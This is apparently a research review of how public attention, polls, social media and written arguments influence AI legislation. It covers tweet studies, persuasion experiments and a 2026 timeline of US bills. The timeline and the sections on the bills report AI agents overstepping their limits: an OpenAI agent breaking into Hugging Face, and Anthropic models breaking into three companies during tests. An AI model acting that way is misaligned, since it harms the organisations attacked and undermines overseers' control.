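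Advocacy groups have started to supply the district polls that offices can't afford. In June 2026 the Tech Oversight Project, which opposed the federal draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, published surveys of both members' districts. Its press release, *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026), reported wide majorities against what it called their efforts to weaken AI laws. A district poll is better evidence of general opinion than letters are, provided that it samples residents fairly and describes the bill neutrally. But the Tech Oversight Project paid for these polls, chose the questions and decided whether to publish the results. Trahan later agreed to let stronger state laws stand, but there is no public evidence that the polls influenced her decision.

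## Does attention on social media and in the press lead legislators to act on AI?

On Twitter, members of Congress have tended to take up issues after the public and the press did, and there is some evidence that they did so with AI in the late 2010s. But the studies behind this finding counted tweets and did not examine whether legislators went on to write, amend or vote for a bill. In 2026, several of the new federal AI bills came before the posts that might seem to have prompted them. The break-in at Hugging Face had a clearer effect on Congress than anything written on X, but it too came after the main provisions of the FRONTIER Act were public.

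### How researchers work out who leads

If Congress and the public start talking about an issue in the same month, either could be following the other. Researchers try to find out which by looking at the order of events over a long period. They count how often each group mentions the issue, then ask whether one group's count last week helps to predict the other group's count this week. A simple version of the equation is

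*C*ₜ = *a* + *b* *C*ₜ₋₁ + *c* *P*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ

Here *C*ₜ is the number of congressional tweets about the issue in week *t*, *P*ₜ₋₁ is the number of public tweets the week before, and *e*ₜ is the part of *C*ₜ that the equation fails to predict. The term with *b* is included because members who posted about Ebola last week will probably post about it again this week, whatever the public does. The number *c* measures how much last week's public tweets add to the forecast. A second equation swaps the two groups. If the public's past tweets help predict Congress's, but Congress's past tweets do little to predict the public's, researchers say that the public leads.

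Suppose *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.01. A hundred extra public tweets in one week would be followed by one extra congressional tweet the next week, half a tweet the week after, a quarter the week after that, and so on, for a total of two. Researchers often report this total, which they call the cumulative response.

Here, to "lead" means only to come first. If a newspaper reveals a scandal on a Friday, people may post about it that evening, while a congressional office takes until Monday to approve a statement. Based on the equation, the public would appear to have prompted the statement, although both groups were reacting to the newspaper. Researchers can add press coverage as a third series, but they can't add every event that might have influenced everyone at once.

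### Which public Congress follows

In *Who Leads?* (2019), Barberá, Casas and colleagues applied this method to the 113th Congress (2013 and 2014). They collected about 650,000 tweets from members, about 45 million from ordinary users, and the output of the 36 largest American news outlets. Software sorted the tweets into topics by which words often occurred together, and the researchers kept 46 political issues, from gun violence to Ebola. They measured the share of attention each group gave each issue every day and compared it with the shares over the previous seven days.

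They also distinguished several groups of users. The general public was a random sample of about 25,000 American users, and the attentive public was 10,000 users who followed at least one of five major news outlets. Party supporters were 10,000 users per party who followed at least three of its members of Congress and none from the other party.

Members of Congress responded most to their own supporters. The model predicted that if Democratic supporters' attention to an issue rose once by ten percentage points, Democrats in Congress would give it about three more points of attention in total over the next fifteen days. The same rise among the attentive public predicted 2.25 points, and among the general public 2 points. Republicans in Congress followed a similar pattern, with 1.75 points for the attentive public and 1.5 for the general public. Influence in the other direction was weaker.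 When Republicans in Congress raised their attention by ten points, their supporters raised theirs by about 1.25 points.

Barberá and colleagues conclude that politicians rarely follow the general public. The gap between two points and three is too small to justify "rarely" by itself, but their conclusion also depends on how little attention most people pay to politics, which means a ten-point jump among the general public hardly ever happens. Members were more responsive to their supporters on the issues those supporters cared about most, and the researchers found no such pattern for the general public. News coverage predicted what members would discuss next and tracked the interests of party supporters more closely than those of other users. The researchers call their analysis descriptive because it can't rule out causes they did not observe.

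The 46 issues did not include AI, and many were partisan disputes over health care, immigration or spending. Researchers, investors and company staff do much of the arguing about AI safety bills on X, and they don't clearly belong to any of the samples. If the finding applies to AI, a member of Congress would be more likely to take up the issue when their own party's followers start posting about it than when AI researchers do.

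State legislators may respond to a wider range of influences. *Bottom Up?*, a study from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, used more than 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021 to trace which issues state lawmakers discussed. It found that they consistently followed debates among members of Congress, with strong evidence that they also responded to the public in their own states and moderate evidence that they responded to regional media. This study is more relevant to the AI laws of California and New York than the work on Congress is. It suggests that a debate about AI in Washington could draw state legislators' attention to the subject, but it also measured only what legislators talked about.

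### Tweets about AI, 2017 to 2019

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) studied whether the public, the press or Congress leads the others in discussing AI. (Daniel Schiff is a political scientist at Purdue University, not the California senator behind the MONITOR Act.) He collected 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence, and every tweet about AI from members of Congress between January 2017 and December 2019. Members sent about 1.1 million tweets in that time, but only 1,477 were about AI, and more than half of the members never mentioned it.

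A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message emphasizes. Schiff searched messages for keywords that marked three frames, and a single message could contain more than one. Words such as "growth" and "startup" marked innovation, and "China" or "arms race" marked competition. The ethics frame covered bias, privacy and fairness, as well as words beginning with "safe", so it would include some of today's arguments about AI safety.

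He then estimated how many extra tweets Congress sent about AI in a week when the public tweeted one standard deviation more than average. The standard deviation is a common measure of how far a typical week strays from the average. In the table, the p-value is the chance of finding a link at least this strong if none existed. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05.

| Public tweets about | Extra congressional tweets that week | Usual weekly number | Rise | p-value |
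|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 1.49 | 6.66 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 0.46 | 2.28 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 1.98 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.03 | 0.81 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

The percentages make a small effect look large. A 22.4% rise is only one or two more tweets a week from the whole of Congress. The baseline for that figure is also puzzling, because 1,477 tweets over three years average about nine a week, which would put the rise nearer 16%.

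Schiff concludes that the public influences Congress only when people talk about AI in general or its economic side, but this is a stronger claim than his estimates support. The estimate for ethics is more than half the size of the one for innovation, but it is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. He therefore found no reliable link for ethics, but this doesn't show that Congress ignored what the public said about it. The estimate for competition with China is close to zero.

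A bigger problem is that the 22.4% compares tweets from the same week, so it can't show who moved first. When Schiff used only public tweets from one, two or three weeks earlier, the effects were smaller and no longer statistically significant. He argues that responses on social media probably take days. He also argues that a common cause is less likely because the link from the public to Congress is strong while the reverse link is weak, with a rise in congressional tweeting accompanied by only 2.4% more public tweeting. But in a same-week comparison, the link between two series is about equally strong whichever one the researcher treats as the cause, and here the p-values are 0.003 in one direction and 0.002 in the other. The percentages differ mainly because congressional tweeting varies much more relative to its average than public tweeting does.

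His second model is better evidence about which group moves first. It includes the *Times* and looks back two weeks, much like the equation above. In this model, the public's tweets accounted for 9% to 10% of the variation in congressional tweeting about AI, and Congress had almost no effect on the public. But when both groups' tweeting jumps in the same week, the calculation has to attribute the jump to one of them, so part of the 9% to 10% may again reflect same-week movement. Schiff warns that his results can't safely be read as causal, since neither model takes account of elections or of events that could prompt everyone to talk about AI.

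The trends over the three years also suggest that Congress got some of its ideas from sources other than the public. The share of its AI tweets that used the ethics frame rose from almost none to about half, while among the public it rose only from 5% or 6% to 8%. Members of Congress may have picked up these concerns from experts, advocacy groups or the press, which was also covering AI ethics more.

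A tweet about AI also doesn't commit the member who posts it to anything. Members count as paying attention to AI whether they praise a local robotics startup or want to regulate the technology. Congress had no frontier AI bills before it in those years, so public attention could not have influenced votes on them.

The debate over AI has changed since Schiff's data ended, almost three years before ChatGPT came out. He notes that an "AI safety" frame has since become popular. Few members posted about AI in 2019. In September 2026, the president, the Speaker of the House and the heads of the largest AI companies all argued about it within three days. One more post probably has less effect when so many people are already talking, although members who now feel obliged to have a position might also read more posts. Twitter has also become X, whose owner, Musk, has an interest in the bills through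 xAI.

### What state legislators clicked on

An experiment can avoid the problem of common causes. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021. They randomly varied the message, so any difference in response beyond chance must come from the message. Some offices received expert information with a fact sheet. Others received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, whom police had misidentified with facial recognition. A control group received only background on the think tank. The fact sheets and stories came in two versions, one about AI's economic and geopolitical importance and the other about its social and ethical effects. All the emails included an invitation to a webinar on AI for state legislators.

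Compared with the control message, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. The two were about equally effective, given the uncertainty in the figures. Engagement meant clicking a link to further material, registering for the webinar or attending it. The percentages are relative, so if, for example, 10 in 100 offices had responded to the control message, 28% more would be about 13 in 100.

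The ethical version worked as well as the economic one with legislators of both parties. This makes it less likely that the members of Congress in Schiff's tweet study were indifferent to public worries about ethics, though state legislators in 2021 are a different group. Offices in better-resourced legislatures engaged more, as did offices in states that had not yet passed any AI law, perhaps because the subject was new to them.

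Schiff and Schiff's experiment measured interest through clicks, although their article for a London School of Economics blog describes the stories as at least as "persuasive" as expert information. A click does not show that anyone read or believed the fact sheet, or how the legislator voted. The legislator may not even have seen it, since a member of staff may have opened the email. The sender also matters, and these messages came from a non-partisan think tank offering a free webinar, at a time when few people wrote to state legislators about AI. A campaign group asking for a vote on a disputed bill in 2026 might get a less favourable response.

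A legislator's office is about as likely to look further after hearing about a real incident as after receiving a fact sheet, so advocates with a true story can be both accurate and interesting.

### How AI became a party issue

Attention can also change which side legislators take. Jacobson and colleagues studied four pieces of AI legislation that states passed between 2019 and 2022 to learn why some had support from both parties while others split them.

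They identify four things that can trigger a partisan split, including how legislators define the problem. In Idaho, a Republican proposed a bill on the software that courts use to assess defendants before trial. He first presented it as a protection against racial bias, and other Republicans disputed that there was any. The bill passed unanimously after he dropped the requirement to prove the software free of bias and asked only that the public be able to inspect it.

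Support for AI legislation also depends on the policy tool. In 2019 Illinois legislators of both parties agreed that employers should tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews, and get their consent. Two years later some Republicans voted against requiring employers to report applicants' race, although the bill had no means of enforcement and a Republican was among its defenders. In the survey, 67% of Democrats preferred formal regulation of AI, compared with 38% of Republicans.

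Two Colorado bills illustrate the other triggers: who takes part and which existing policy area the bill seems to belong to. In 2021, insurers and chambers of commerce testified against a bill on AI in insurance pricing, while civil-rights and consumer groups spoke for it. It passed on party lines. The next year, six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition by police and schools, only two witnesses opposed it, and some Republicans voted for it. Jacobson and colleagues argue that covering schools as well as the police also kept the bill from becoming another fight over criminal justice. They call this "subsystem shopping", which means presenting a new issue as part of whichever policy area offers the best chance of agreement.

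Public attention does not appear to have driven these bills. In Idaho, a trade group for bail insurers helped draft the bill because risk-assessment software threatened its members' business. But the study covered only four bills, all successful, and partisan conflict may have done the most damage to bills that failed. All four also dealt with particular uses of AI, not the risks of frontier models.

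The findings partly fit the federal bills of 2026. Catastrophic risk was a new problem that neither party owned, and both the original FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act had sponsors from each party. The proposed ban on superintelligence, a much harsher tool, had no Republican sponsors. The Kill Switch Act fits the theory less well, because a compulsory shutdown mechanism is not a mild measure. Jacobson and colleagues also suggest that policy areas the public notices may be more prone to partisan conflict. If so, a viral post could lead more legislators to talk about AI while making a bipartisan bill harder to pass. For instance, when President Trump called an AI takeover a "hoax", he gave Republicans a reason to treat the subject as a test of loyalty.

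### Which came first in 2026?

Nobody has yet published a time-series study of Congress and AI in 2026, and a handful of bills would be too few for one. The bills' dates can still rule out some explanations of why legislators acted.

| Date in 2026 | Events and public statements | In Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | – | Obernolte and Trahan publish their draft of the Great American AI Act |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in but doesn't know who did it | – |
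| 21 July | OpenAI says that its agent was responsible | Senator Mark Warner introduces the Secure AI Development Act |
| 23 July | – | FRONTIER Act and AI Kill Switch Act |
| 30 July | Anthropic says that its models broke into three companies during tests | – |
| 26 August | METR, an independent evaluator, publishes its assessment of the OpenAI incident | – |
| 3 September | – | Sanders and Casar announce their ban on superintelligence |
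| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic and explains why on X | – |
| 9 September | – | Stop Rogue AI Act announced; Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation of OpenAI |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower development; Altman, Hassabis and Musk agree | – |
| 23 September | – | Sanders and Casar unveil their bill |
| November | Democrats win both chambers | Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act; draft of the SAFE AI Act |
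| 3 December | – | Senator Adam Schiff introduces the MONITOR Act |

The FRONTIER Act was least influenced by the summer's events. The June draft would already have required large developers to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Its definition of catastrophic risk covered a model that takes harmful action without meaningful human oversight, which is close to what happened at Hugging Face a few weeks later. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) reported that the sponsors had drawn the new bill from that draft. The break-in may have made them file it sooner, but Obernolte gave other reasons. He said he wanted Congress to keep up with the technology without undermining innovation (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin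 offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

Warner's bill would set up a framework for testing frontier models before release, along with voluntary incident reporting. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) dates the bill to 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted its role. Senate staff don't normally write a bill in a day, so Warner had probably been preparing it already. Hugging Face's announcement five days earlier might have affected the timing.

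The Kill Switch Act is the bill most likely to have been a response to the incident. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* reports that Lieu and Moran cited OpenAI's disclosure when they introduced the bill two days later. Lieu also cited the Trump administration's use of export controls to hold back two Anthropic models over security concerns, so the break-in was not his only reason. It is also unclear how much of the text he and Moran had written before 21 July. Like everyone else, they learned of the incident from a company's public statement and the press coverage, so we cannot separate the effect of the event from the effect of the attention it received.

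Other members used the break-in to argue for things they already wanted. Obernolte said at a hearing that it showed how urgent the work was at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that his June draft would have funded. After Anthropic reported its own incidents, Trahan posted on X that AI safety could not run "on the honor system" and that Congress should move the FRONTIER Act. Outside commentators also used the break-in to argue for action. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026), published on 30 July, a week after the first bills, called for an investigation.

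Coxon's resignation thread in September attracted far more notice than most. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". (WLRN reported this as "in a decade", which is about six years later.) Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before. The difference this time, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, was that important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). He also said he thought the risk from current models was low.

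The thread can't have prompted the proposed ban on superintelligence, which Sanders and Casar had announced five days earlier. They unveiled the bill on 23 September, after the thread and the company leaders' calls for a slowdown, so either could have affected its wording or helped it attract endorsements. The thread probably didn't prompt the Stop Rogue AI Act either, although Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced that bill the day after the thread. WLRN reports that they cited the Hugging Face incident. Their bill would have the federal standards agency, NIST, write guidance on identifying and monitoring AI agents, which has little to do with Coxon's fears about superintelligence. A third proposal, by Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, revises a bill that Thune and Klobuchar introduced in 2023.

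Hawley's investigation is the closest thing to a documented response to the warnings, though it is not a bill. On 9 September he sent OpenAI a six-page letter demanding documents. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack By Rogue* (2026) gives his stated reason as "new, disturbing evidence". MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that he relied on METR's assessment, which found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. He also mentioned researchers who had warned of existential threats, and Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, says that he used these recent warnings to bolster his case. The warnings probably helped him present an inquiry that had other main grounds, since he could hardly have planned the whole letter in the day after Coxon's posts.

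According to Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), Coxon called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and argued that such attacks might make American laboratories more willing to slow down. If his posts influenced anyone in Congress, they did so partly by reminding legislators of the attack, so the attack and the posts should not be treated as rival causes.

When the company leaders called for a slowdown, the House had one working week left before a break that would last until after the midterm elections. Any effect on new bills would therefore have been easier to see in November and December, when Trahan rewrote the FRONTIER Act and other members put forward the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. The rewrite and the two other bills came after the break-in, the thread and the leaders' statements, so any of these could have played a part. But the midterms had also given Democrats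 control of the next Congress, which was reason enough for Democratic sponsors to ask for more.

The SAFE AI Act is the bill whose content most closely matches an earlier public appeal. Its draft would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, and Amodei had called for slower development two months earlier. But Sanders and Casar had proposed a pause on advanced development nine days before Amodei's essay, so the idea was already circulating in Congress. To find out where the bill's provision came from, a researcher would need early drafts or an account from the staff who wrote it.

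## Does reading arguments about AI regulation change people's minds?

In the experiments published so far, reading one short argument about AI shifted support for regulating it by a few points. Only one research team surveyed its participants again, about two months later, and it no longer detected the change. Newspaper op-eds on other subjects have had larger effects, which lasted at least a month. But the participants read texts that researchers chose for them, and there seems to be no published experiment on arguments about a named AI safety bill.

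As in the experiment with emails to state legislative offices, the researchers randomly assign people to different texts. A control group usually reads nothing.

### Promises and warnings about jobs

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Three of their four groups read a short statement by an invented politician. In the pessimistic version, he or she warned that automation and AI would eliminate jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. A balanced version combined the two. Participants had to correctly answer questions about what they had read before they could continue.

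In the control group, 64% of people wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

"Intervene" could mean many things, including subsidies, and the pattern was much weaker when people chose from a list of nine specific policies. Support for regulating big technology companies more strongly or breaking them up rose slightly, and by similar amounts, after all three statements, including the optimistic one. However, support for a tax on robots was higher among readers of the pessimistic statement than among readers of the optimistic one. A warning can therefore persuade people that the government should act without creating the support for a particular law that a bill's sponsor needs.

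Each statement mostly affected people who did not already agree with it. The pessimistic statement increased concern about job losses mainly among people who were initially optimistic about technology and work, and the optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who were initially pessimistic. If arguments about AI simply hardened existing opinions, each statement would have mostly affected the people who already agreed with it.

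Battiston and colleagues also offered participants a choice of three real petitions on the website Change.org. Almost 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% did so when a link appeared at the end of the survey. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered stated willingness to sign by about three percentage points, but the pessimistic statement had no clear effect, so the paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", is too broad. The researchers could not match signatures to statements, so they don't know whether any of them affected how many people signed. The gap between 43% and 3% suggests that advocates who want people to write to legislators should not rely on stated intentions.

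The team questioned 2,991 of the participants again in December 2024 and January 2025. The four groups no longer differed in how much they wanted politicians to intervene or in which policies they preferred. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had fallen, so participants had other politics to think about. The researchers would also probably have missed an effect that had shrunk from 6.7 points to three, because with roughly 750 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to five points between two groups.

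### Beliefs move further than policy views

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) divided 2,142 Americans into those who read one paragraph about AI and those who read none. Some read a positive paragraph about how AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by up to 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. Others read a negative paragraph about how AI's electricity use could match Ireland's yearly consumption if Google added AI to every search.

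Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100. The positive paragraph raised their rating of AI's effect on the environment by 20.5 points, and the negative one lowered it by 29.4. Their views on regulation changed only about a fifth as much. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies averaged 42 in the control group. It was 5.4 points higher after the negative paragraph and 4.2 points lower after the positive one.

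The paper's abstract lists lower support for regulation among the effects of positive messages, but the drop of 4.2 points was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, as the researchers acknowledge in their results. They also used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. This was legitimate because they had registered their predictions in advance, but it made the 5% threshold easier to reach. In a two-sided test, the p-value for the negative paragraph would double from 0.027 to about 0.054, which would also narrowly miss the threshold.

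The positive paragraph had a much larger effect on support for government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling (15.4 points). Brodeur and colleagues suggest this is because the paragraph and the policy were both about saving energy in buildings. If they are right, an argument about one clause of an AI bill might change people's opinion of that clause more than general praise or criticism of AI would.

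Crediting the paragraph to a scientist rather than a news outlet made almost no difference. This is only slight evidence against the idea that criticisms of SB 1047 became more persuasive once respected people repeated them, because an unnamed scientist is a much weaker messenger than Fei-Fei Li or Nancy Pelosi, whom California Democrats had known for decades.

Another team tested longer texts in May 2024. About 3,000 Americans read a one-sentence definition of AI, and some then read a mock news article of roughly 400 words about its benefits or its risks. The article on risks lowered people's ratings of AI's effects on jobs, health care, education and other parts of life by 0.80 on a seven-point scale, but raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by only 0.21. The article on benefits raised their ratings of AI's effects by 0.40 but had no detectable effect on their views about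 regulation.

| What people read | Question about regulation | Effect of the warning | Effect of the optimistic text | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician's statement on jobs | Should politicians intervene? | +6.7 percentage points | −2.6 percentage points | No difference after about two months |
| Paragraph on energy | Stricter environmental rules for AI companies, from −100 to 100 | +5.4 | −4.2, possibly chance | None |
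| Mock news article | Importance of federal regulation, from 1 to 7 | +0.21 | None detected | None |

The warnings in the second and third rows moved the average answer by about 3% of the scale's length. Optimistic arguments about AI did little to reduce support for regulation in any of the three experiments. But opponents of AI safety bills seldom rely on optimism alone. They also argue that a bill will hurt startups, end open-source development or help China, and the experiments did not test these claims.

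*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a newer experiment, ran in June 2026, showed people videos and measured their support for AI-specific regulation, according to its registration. Its results do not seem to be public yet.

### War, extinction and other catastrophes

Researchers tested messages about catastrophic AI risks well before ChatGPT. In 2019 Zhang and Dafoe published *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, which describes an experiment on messages about an arms race between the United States and China. One group read a text that said America should invest heavily to stay ahead and quoted a national security official. Two other groups read that an arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war. One of these texts quoted Elon Musk, and the other quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

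Only the text quoting Musk had a clear effect. It reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI, by 27% according to the researchers, but did not clearly increase support for cooperating with China. The text quoting Hawking contained the same warning about war but changed little. Small differences in wording may matter a great deal, or one of the two results may be due to chance. The appeal to stay ahead of China also had no clear effect, although critics of AI safety bills have relied on it since.

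*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some from Britain. Participants saw five headlines with opening lines, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*. Headlines about human extinction and other catastrophes raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the effect was less certain, and it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the large number of predictions tested.

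Critics of the extinction debate worry that it distracts people from bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this. In their second experiment, extinction headlines seemed to lower people's ratings of how serious AI's immediate harms would be, but the third experiment, which had more participants, showed no such effect. People who had read about extinction still considered the immediate harms more likely. The experiments did not test a related complaint, that legislators who work on catastrophic risk have less time for deepfakes or scams. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about their support for AI governance, but do not discuss the answers in their short article.

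Tone may also affect support for regulation. When 1,200 Americans read messages about existential risk from AI, hopeful messages increased support for regulation the most, partly because they made people more confident that regulation could work. Frightening messages did the most to make the danger seem serious.

Campaigners disagree about whether to mention extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue against it because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and pay more attention to dangers they can relate to their own lives. To test this, they wrote 18 messages on six themes and showed them to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst.

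This method ranks messages against one another without a control group, so it can't show whether any of them changed an opinion. A message about extinction could come last and still persuade people, as the headlines in the earlier experiments did. Each theme also had only three messages, and a single unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact their representative, but people's predictions about this are unreliable, as the Change.org experiment showed. Several of the researchers also work for organisations that want the public to press for AI regulation, and they argue for that goal in the paper.

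### A campaign message test from August 2026

Campaigns often test messages on small groups before paying to spread them. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script to show which lines they like, and a discussion usually follows. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these tests, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The firm does not disclose who paid for the research, how it recruited participants or how many there were. The document reads like advice to a campaign for AI safety rules, since it mainly concludes that there is a "compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails".

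The script in favour of regulation did best when it began with present worries, such as jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, and then described the break-in at Hugging Face before turning to future catastrophes. The first-round script had relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The claim that AI makes people "dumber" also did poorly, because AI users did not think it was true of them. In the second round, the word "dehumanizing" worked better, especially with liberals.

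Participants in the first round supported all six policies they heard about, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The policies in the second round's script included government testing, incident reports and a way to switch off AI in a crisis. Conservatives preferred specific measures like these to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or officials to enforce them badly.

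Few participants believed the opposing script's promises of longer lives, more food and faster economic growth. Participants also rejected the ideas that AI would solve its own energy problem or serve as an endlessly patient tutor for children. The most serious objection to regulation that Engagious described came from some conservative men among the participants, who worried that America would restrain itself but China would not be restrained. Most of these men still supported a binding international agreement. The arguments that failed were promises about the technology, so the test does not show how voters would react to an informed criticism of a bill's liability clause.

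Engagious's test could not measure the "sizable persuasive effect" that the firm claims for the Hugging Face story. The firm did not randomly assign people to hear the script with or without the story. Between the two rounds, it changed several other parts of the script, and the break-in became better known. People in a focus group also influence one another. The test does suggest that the story may have worked because a real event made a danger from science fiction seem possible. An experiment could check this by giving half of a large sample the same script without the story.

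### Op-eds and the people who read them for a living

*The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) provides the best evidence that a written argument can have a lasting effect. The researchers recruited 3,571 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small tasks, and gave each person either one of five real op-eds or none. The op-eds took libertarian positions on Amtrak (the national passenger railway), climate change, a flat income tax, health care for veterans and Wall Street.

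All five op-eds moved readers toward the writer's position, by between 0.43 and 0.92 points on a seven-point scale. That is two to four times the effect that the mock article about AI's risks had on support for regulation. The effects may be larger partly because the researchers chose questions that closely matched each op-ed's argument. Coppock and colleagues also describe the effects as shifts of 10 to 20 percentage points. About half of the effect remained after ten days, and nearly as much remained after thirty. Republicans moved more than Democrats, as one might expect with libertarian op-eds, but Democrats moved in the same direction.

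The researchers repeated the experiment, without the climate op-ed, on people closer to policymaking. They emailed 32,498 journalists, academics, lobbyists, financiers, congressional aides, and state policymakers and their staff, and 2,181 took part. The op-eds also shifted these readers' views, but by about half as much. The average effect was 0.28 standard deviations for them and 0.52 for the public, according to the corrected figures in *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*. The effects on professionals also varied more. The op-ed about Wall Street had nearly as large an effect on professionals as on the public, but the one about veterans had a large effect on the public and only a small one on professionals.

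The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, employed two of the three researchers and paid the Mechanical Turk participants. It agreed in advance that the researchers could publish whatever they found. Its scholars had also written four of the five op-eds, so it had an interest in finding that op-eds work. The study's design still makes the results hard to dismiss on those grounds, because each op-ed changed opinions on its own subject and almost none on the others. Participants who were only trying to please the researchers would have had to guess, a month later, which of the five subjects they were supposed to have changed their minds about.

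These findings probably apply in part to AI bills. Most people know less about SB 1047 or the FRONTIER Act than about Wall Street, so an op-ed might be the first argument they read about either bill and could move them further. An opposing op-ed could then move them back just as easily. The 7% of professionals who agreed to take part may have been unusually willing to consider new arguments. Congressional aides were only one group among many, so the average of 0.28 is weak evidence about them in particular.

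### From a forced reading to a real feed

Survey experiments measure how a text affects people who read it, but most people never read an argument about an AI bill. Researchers take steps to ensure that their participants read the text. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three experiments on AI bias with 7,867 Americans, who had to keep each message on screen for at least 30 seconds. People on X can scroll past a post much sooner. The September 2026 post that wrongly said all AI development would stop had 309,000 views when Gary Marcus recorded its figures. Even if every view had come from a different American adult, only about one in 900 American adults would have seen it.

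Big news misses most people as well. Most of the participants in the Engagious groups had not heard of the Hugging Face break-in.

Field experiments have found much weaker effects than surveys. Coppock and colleagues describe one in which researchers sent randomly chosen residents of Virginia the *Washington Post*, the *Washington Times* or neither. The newspapers made little difference to political knowledge, opinions about events or turnout, although both increased support for the Democratic candidate for governor. Another study compared the effects of newspaper stories in the laboratory and in the field. Some attitudes changed a lot in the laboratory, but in the field only one attitude changed clearly among the many outcomes measured. Many people in the field studies may not have read what they received, so the results show roughly what a campaign can expect from sending people an argument,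 not the effect of reading it.

People also often choose to read arguments they already agree with. In March 2026, 89 people completed the same survey before and after an event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. But 93% of them already believed before the event that reducing the risk should be a global priority, which left little room for an increase, and that figure rose to 96%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the self-described experts raised theirs and a fifth lowered it. The survey had no control group, so it can't show how much of the change came from the arguments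 rather than from sitting in a sympathetic audience and answering the same questions twice.

In a real debate, readers see arguments from both sides. Fei-Fei Li and Yoshua Bengio published opposing op-eds about SB 1047 in the same magazine nine days apart. The experiments usually gave each person only one side. The exception is the balanced statement about jobs, which raised demand for intervention by 4.0 points, compared with 6.7 for the warning alone. This suggests an opposing argument weakens a warning without cancelling it, at least when one politician makes both arguments and promises to act on both.

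### How large a shift to expect

A simple formula shows why an argument that persuades its readers can still leave public opinion almost unchanged. If a share *r* of voters read an argument, it moves support among them by *e* percentage points, and a share *k* of that effect lasts, then support among all voters changes by

*r* × *e* × *k*.

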